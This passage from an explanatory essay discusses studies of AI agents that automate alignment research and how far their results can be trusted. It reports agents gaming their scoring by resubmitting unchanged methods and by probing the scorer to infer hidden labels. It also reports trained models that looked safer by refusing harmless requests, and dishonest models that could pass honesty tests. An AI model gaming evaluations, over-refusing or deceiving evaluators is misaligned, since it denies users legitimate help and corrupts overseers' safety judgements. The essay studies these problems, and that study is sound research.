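|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.6 |
| Second | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.4 |
| Third | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.1 |

The overall score is the geometric mean, which here is the cube root of 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.1, or 0.29. The ordinary average would be 0.37. If the third benchmark had not improved, the overall score would be zero, so an agent can't score well by improving one benchmark and ignoring the others.

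Chen and colleagues also tested the methods in ways the agents had not optimised for. The top method for each of the ten failures beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw. When another language model held conversations designed to provoke the bad behaviour, the chosen methods did better than the untrained model for almost every failure and conversation length. The methods also worked on models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large.

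The gains varied a lot. The best method for deception closed 82% of the gap, while the best one for sycophancy closed about 26%. All ten chosen methods also made the model worse at following detailed instructions, five of them by between 9.5 and 12 percentage points. The team disqualified methods that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, but this check could miss a drop of up to about 11 to 13 points.

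In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the trained model scored 65% on alignment, compared with 72% for the released model. The score came from the same kind of audit that the agent had been optimising for, and it covers only the ten failures.

### How far to trust the measurements

A good score on a benchmark that is too narrow is weak evidence that a method works. When Chen and colleagues gave a team of agents only one benchmark for prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a document), the winning method closed 70.9% of the gap. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, it widened the gap by 11.9% and closed it by 2.0%, respectively.

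Even with several benchmarks, gains near the top of the leaderboard may not be real. The team audited methods from different places on the leaderboard for deception, scoring them from 1 to 10, where lower is safer. The untrained model scored 7.5, a mid-ranked method 5.4, and the winner 5.7. The team audited only four methods for each of two failures, so this is a reason for caution more than a firm finding.

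A model can also look safer by refusing harmless requests. In a separate week-long run, agents trained a 32-billion-parameter model to avoid ten kinds of unsafe behaviour at once. The highest-scoring attempt reached 48.0, but it produced a model that refused more harmless requests than the original. The best attempt that didn't increase these refusals scored 21.6.

The agents also cheated occasionally. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly for resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. None of the 39 became a method the team reported.

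### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues paid 28 researchers to propose training methods for the same benchmarks. The researchers averaged 2.5 years of experience in AI safety, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours per idea and produced 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. Chen's team then implemented each idea faithfully.

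The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures. On three of them, no human idea both passed the check on general abilities and scored above zero.

However, the agents could learn from every attempt, while the researchers never saw a result and so couldn't revise their ideas. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison. The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to overtake the best human idea, which would be about 20 attempts at an even pace. Their advantage may have come from repeated testing rather than better first ideas.

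The agents' score is also the best of roughly 150 for each failure, which biases it upwards, as the team acknowledges. If all 150 methods were equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best would appear about 8 points better than it was. Luck was less able to inflate the scores of human ideas, because there were only about four ideas per failure and the team averaged each idea's score over three training runs.

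The winning ideas were sometimes similar to the human ones. For deception, the best human idea and the best agent method both trained the model to give the answer it gives when nobody is pressing it to lie. The agent's version added pairs of examples that were identical except that one contained a true statement and the other a false one. The agent's version performed better, but a reviewer scoring the core idea for novelty would probably have rated the two about the same.

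### Novelty ratings in the study

No human expert rated the ideas for novelty before the agents ran them, but language models rated some. Chen and colleagues had three models search the literature and score ideas from 1 to 100 for how much they differed from earlier work and how surprising they were. The researchers used these ratings to compare human ideas with the agents' ideas, not to test whether novelty predicted results.

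They came closer to such a test in two extra runs, where an agent could train a method only if a language model had rated it above 60 for surprise. The table compares the winners with those of the ordinary runs:

| | Sycophancy | Power seeking |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty of the winner, ordinary run | 39 | 42 |
| Novelty of the winner, filtered run | 64 | 66 |
| Benchmark score with the filter | Better | About the same |
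| Safety in audits with the filter | Worse | Much better |

Requiring novelty did not lower the benchmark score in either case, which is encouraging for anyone who wants agents to explore. But the audits gave opposite results, and each failure had only one filtered run. When the team repeated other sycophancy runs under identical conditions, the results varied by more than the differences they were trying to measure, so chance could explain much of what the table shows.

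The filter was also weak because agents could resubmit a rejected proposal as often as they liked, so some proposals may have passed because of better wording or a lucky rating. And since the less surprising ideas were never trained in the filtered runs, those runs can't be used to test whether ratings would have separated good ideas from bad ones.

The study's records could support a much better test. Each of the 1,601 methods has a description that the agent wrote before seeing any result, and nearly all have a measured outcome or a recorded reason for rejection. Human reviewers could rate a sample of the descriptions for novelty without seeing the scores. This test would include many more ideas than the 43-project study did, and the outcomes would not depend on other reviewers' opinions.

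Analysts would need to compare ideas from the same stage of a run, because later ideas build on earlier successes. Chen and colleagues found, for example, that more complex methods scored higher overall, but that the relationship weakened or reversed among methods from the same stage. Range restriction would also be a problem, because 98% of the sycophancy methods used the same basic approach.

### Breadth and starting points

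Chen and colleagues also measured the breadth of the agents' ideas. They sorted the methods into families and calculated the entropy of each stretch of a run:

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*,

where *p* is the share of methods in each family. With eight equally common families, the entropy is 3 bits. If 92% of methods belong to one family and 8% to another, it is about 0.4 bits.

Across the ten failures, breadth stayed roughly flat or declined slightly while the best score kept rising, and the team concluded that breadth doesn't correlate with performance. This is weak evidence, because the best score so far can never fall and would have risen alongside almost any pattern of breadth. A better test would make some teams search more widely than others and compare their final scores.

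The team did something similar for jailbreaks. Seven teams of agents started with no human idea, seven with one human idea shared by all five agents, and seven with a different human idea for each agent. The teams with five different ideas began with more variety than those with a shared idea (1.9 bits vs. 1.5), but the difference disappeared within about 20 methods. In the second half of the runs, all three kinds of team had about 0.4 bits of variety. The teams without human ideas finished slightly ahead, though the difference could be due to chance.

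In a larger comparison across the seven failures, 30 runs that started from a human idea also did about as well as 30 that didn't. The agents could abandon the human idea after giving it a fair try. The result suggests that these agents didn't need a person to choose their starting point, but they may still have benefited from human research, because all of them had read the same kind of literature survey.

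### Learning from a weaker teacher

An earlier study found that different starting points helped. Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave agents the problem of training a strong model with labels from a weaker one (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, April 2026). People may face a similar problem when they supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

The measure was the performance gap recovered:

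PGR = (new method − weak teacher) / (strong model trained on correct labels − weak teacher).

If the weak teacher is right 60% of the time and the strong model would reach 80% with correct labels, a method that reaches 75% recovers 15 of the 20 percentage points between them, so its PGR is 0.75.

The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 within five days, for about $18,000. The agents worked for about 800 hours in total and could invent new methods, so the two efforts were not equal.

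The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so they could tune their methods to the test. Some worked out the correct label for a question by changing only that answer and checking whether the score rose. Wen and colleagues had not foreseen this or the agents' other tricks, and they recommend testing every discovery on entirely new data.

The team's own tests on new data had mixed results. The best method also worked for checking solutions to mathematics and programming problems. A second method worked for mathematics but failed for programming, where it relied on an ability that the strong model lacked. The team then tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect that they used the model's own judgements poorly, but did not show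 that a better version would work.

Nobody rated these ideas for novelty, but the study has some anecdotal evidence on whether people can spot good ideas in advance. Agents succeeded in many directions the researchers had expected to fail. In early trials, the team had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas before any experiments. Agents that worked from this pool did much worse than those that developed ideas as they went along, partly because many ideas that sounded principled did not work. This is consistent with the 43-project study, where scores fell after execution.

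The nine agents made faster progress and finished higher when each began with a different broad direction. Otherwise, they soon concentrated on a few approaches. The August study may have found no such benefit because its agents started with a literature survey, ran on a newer model and received specific ideas instead of broad directions. The April result may also be partly due to chance, because it comes from one team of agents in each condition.

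Clark (2026), in *Import AI 454*, a newsletter on AI research, wrote that agents able to propose good research directions would take over the only meaningful role people had played in the April study. The August agents partly took over this role, but people still chose the failures, the benchmarks and the rules, and the single-benchmark runs show how much those choices matter.

### When people can't judge the result

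*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner's blog version of the August study, argues that this research is fairly safe to automate because "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides what works. The paper refers more cautiously to benchmarks chosen in advance, which is more accurate because people chose the benchmarks and language models grade some of the answers.

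The argument responds to *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute. They warn that automated research could convince a developer that a dangerous model is safe even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. They are concerned about tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically wrong.

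One such task is deciding what an experiment shows about a future model. A developer can't safely release a powerful model just to see whether it does serious harm, so researchers have to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and judge how much they can infer about the new model from the results. If they judge wrongly, they may not be able to tell from the experiments.

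A developer can also become far too confident when combining results from several papers, even if every paper is correct. Suppose a developer thinks a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and then reads ten papers, each reporting a result that is three times as likely if the model is safe. If the results are independent, the odds that the model is safe become 3¹⁰ to 1, a probability above 99.99%. But if all ten depend on the same doubtful assumption, together they may be worth no more than one result, which would make the odds 3 to 1 and the probability 75%.

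Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that human researchers make these mistakes too, but expect them to be harder to catch in the work of AI agents. Training an agent to win human approval removes only the errors that people notice. Agents also make unfamiliar mistakes. For example, one might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model under test what the researchers are looking for. Copies of the same model are likely to share blind spots, and a large volume of papers leaves reviewers less time for each.

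They also count choosing between research directions as one of these tasks. This matters for novelty ratings because a funder who uses them to choose directions may never find out that the choices were bad. In most sciences, later experiments expose such mistakes, but in alignment the developer might release the model first.

The paper makes a theoretical argument and doesn't estimate how often such errors occur or how much worse they would be than in human research. It gives good reason not to treat reviewers' approval as proof of safety, but doesn't show that people working without agents would do better.

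### The case for optimism

Jan Leike, an alignment researcher who co-wrote the April study, has proposed building what he calls a minimum viable product for alignment. Carlsmith develops this idea in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* The first automated researchers would need to be only as good as the best human experts, so people could start by evaluating roughly the kind of research they already judge, rather than superhuman work.

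The April study offers some support for this. Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and checking the agents' solutions than they would have spent inventing them. But they had correct labels to check against, which the harder problems lack. They also expect agents rewarded only for results to eventually produce ideas that people find hard to verify.

Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds of research: work that aims to improve a number, ordinary empirical science, and conceptual research, which people can evaluate only by thinking about it. He considers much of alignment research ordinary empirical science, which people have evaluated fairly well in the past. He is less confident that people can evaluate conceptual research, since fields such as philosophy have a weaker record of reaching agreement. He proposes automating the empirical work first and using it to develop better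 ways of checking the rest.

One of those ways is to study how a model's behaviour carries over from easy tasks to hard ones. Suppose people can check physics problems at the first two levels of difficulty but not the third. They could train a model on the first level and test it on the second. If it does well, that is some evidence that it will also do well on the third. Carlsmith notes that this fails if the model is deliberately misleading its evaluators.

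The main disagreement is about that last step. Bowkis and colleagues object that nobody can confirm success at the third level if nobody can check the answers. They suggest practising on problems where the answer is known but hidden from the evaluator, such as research finished after a model's training data ended, or questions that only experts can judge. Success on these problems would make Carlsmith's plan more credible, although a future model might still behave differently from the ones tested.

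A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Carlsmith's essay *can we safely automate alignment research* argues that companies can ultimately measure progress in AI capabilities by revenue, while measuring progress in alignment depends on human judgement that may be faulty. If so, capabilities research may be easier to automate. Carlsmith accepts that alignment may be unusually hard to evaluate, and that a mistake in a safety assessment could do far more harm than a failed training run.

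### A novelty rating for two proposals

One example in the August paper is a proposal for reducing sycophancy. A model answers a question, and the user replies, "Are you sure?" The researchers collect one response in which the model keeps its answer and one in which it changes it, then train the model to prefer the first. Preference training is a standard technique, and others have used artificial conversations to reduce sycophancy. Having the target model generate both responses is new, so a reviewer might give the idea a 5 out of 10 for novelty.

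An evaluator could use that rating, along with the papers the reviewer cites, to find similar results and check whether the team is about to repeat an old experiment. The evaluator couldn't use them to determine whether the method reduces sycophancy. Training takes about 30 minutes and the benchmarks take about another 30, so the evaluator may as well run the experiment.

If the score improves, the evaluator should next check whether the model has simply stopped changing its answers. Such a model would do well on tests where the user is wrong, so the tests also need to include cases where the user is right. This is a question about soundness, and it is equally important whatever the idea's novelty score.

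Some measurable experiments take days instead of minutes, so a team has to choose which ones to run. For these, Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to forecast which methods will work, which is more direct than rating their novelty.

The second proposal, adapted from an example by Bowkis and colleagues, is much harder to evaluate. It would train an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, then have the agent design a new test for a more capable model. Suppose nobody has published anything similar and a reviewer gives the proposal an 8 for novelty.

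The evaluator most needs to know how often a dishonest model would pass, and cannot infer this from the rating of 8. Suppose half of the models are honest, and 95% of the honest ones pass. A model that passes is then 95% likely to be honest if 5% of dishonest models pass, but only 61% likely if 60% of them do.

Researchers could estimate how often lying models pass the test by training some models to lie and testing them. But a more capable model might lie in ways that those models don't, so researchers would have to judge how well the result applies to it. That judgement is harder when the test is novel, because there is no record of past failures to learn from.

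Novelty could still be valuable here because a new kind of test may not share the assumptions behind the existing evidence. In the example of the ten papers that all relied on one assumption, the model was 75% likely to be safe. An equally strong result that didn't rely on that assumption would raise this to 90%, while ten more papers like the first ten might add nothing. But an ordinary novelty rating doesn't measure this independence, because a test can be unlike anything in the literature and still depend on the same assumption. An evaluator would learn more by asking reviewers to list the assumptions that the new test shares with the existing evidence.
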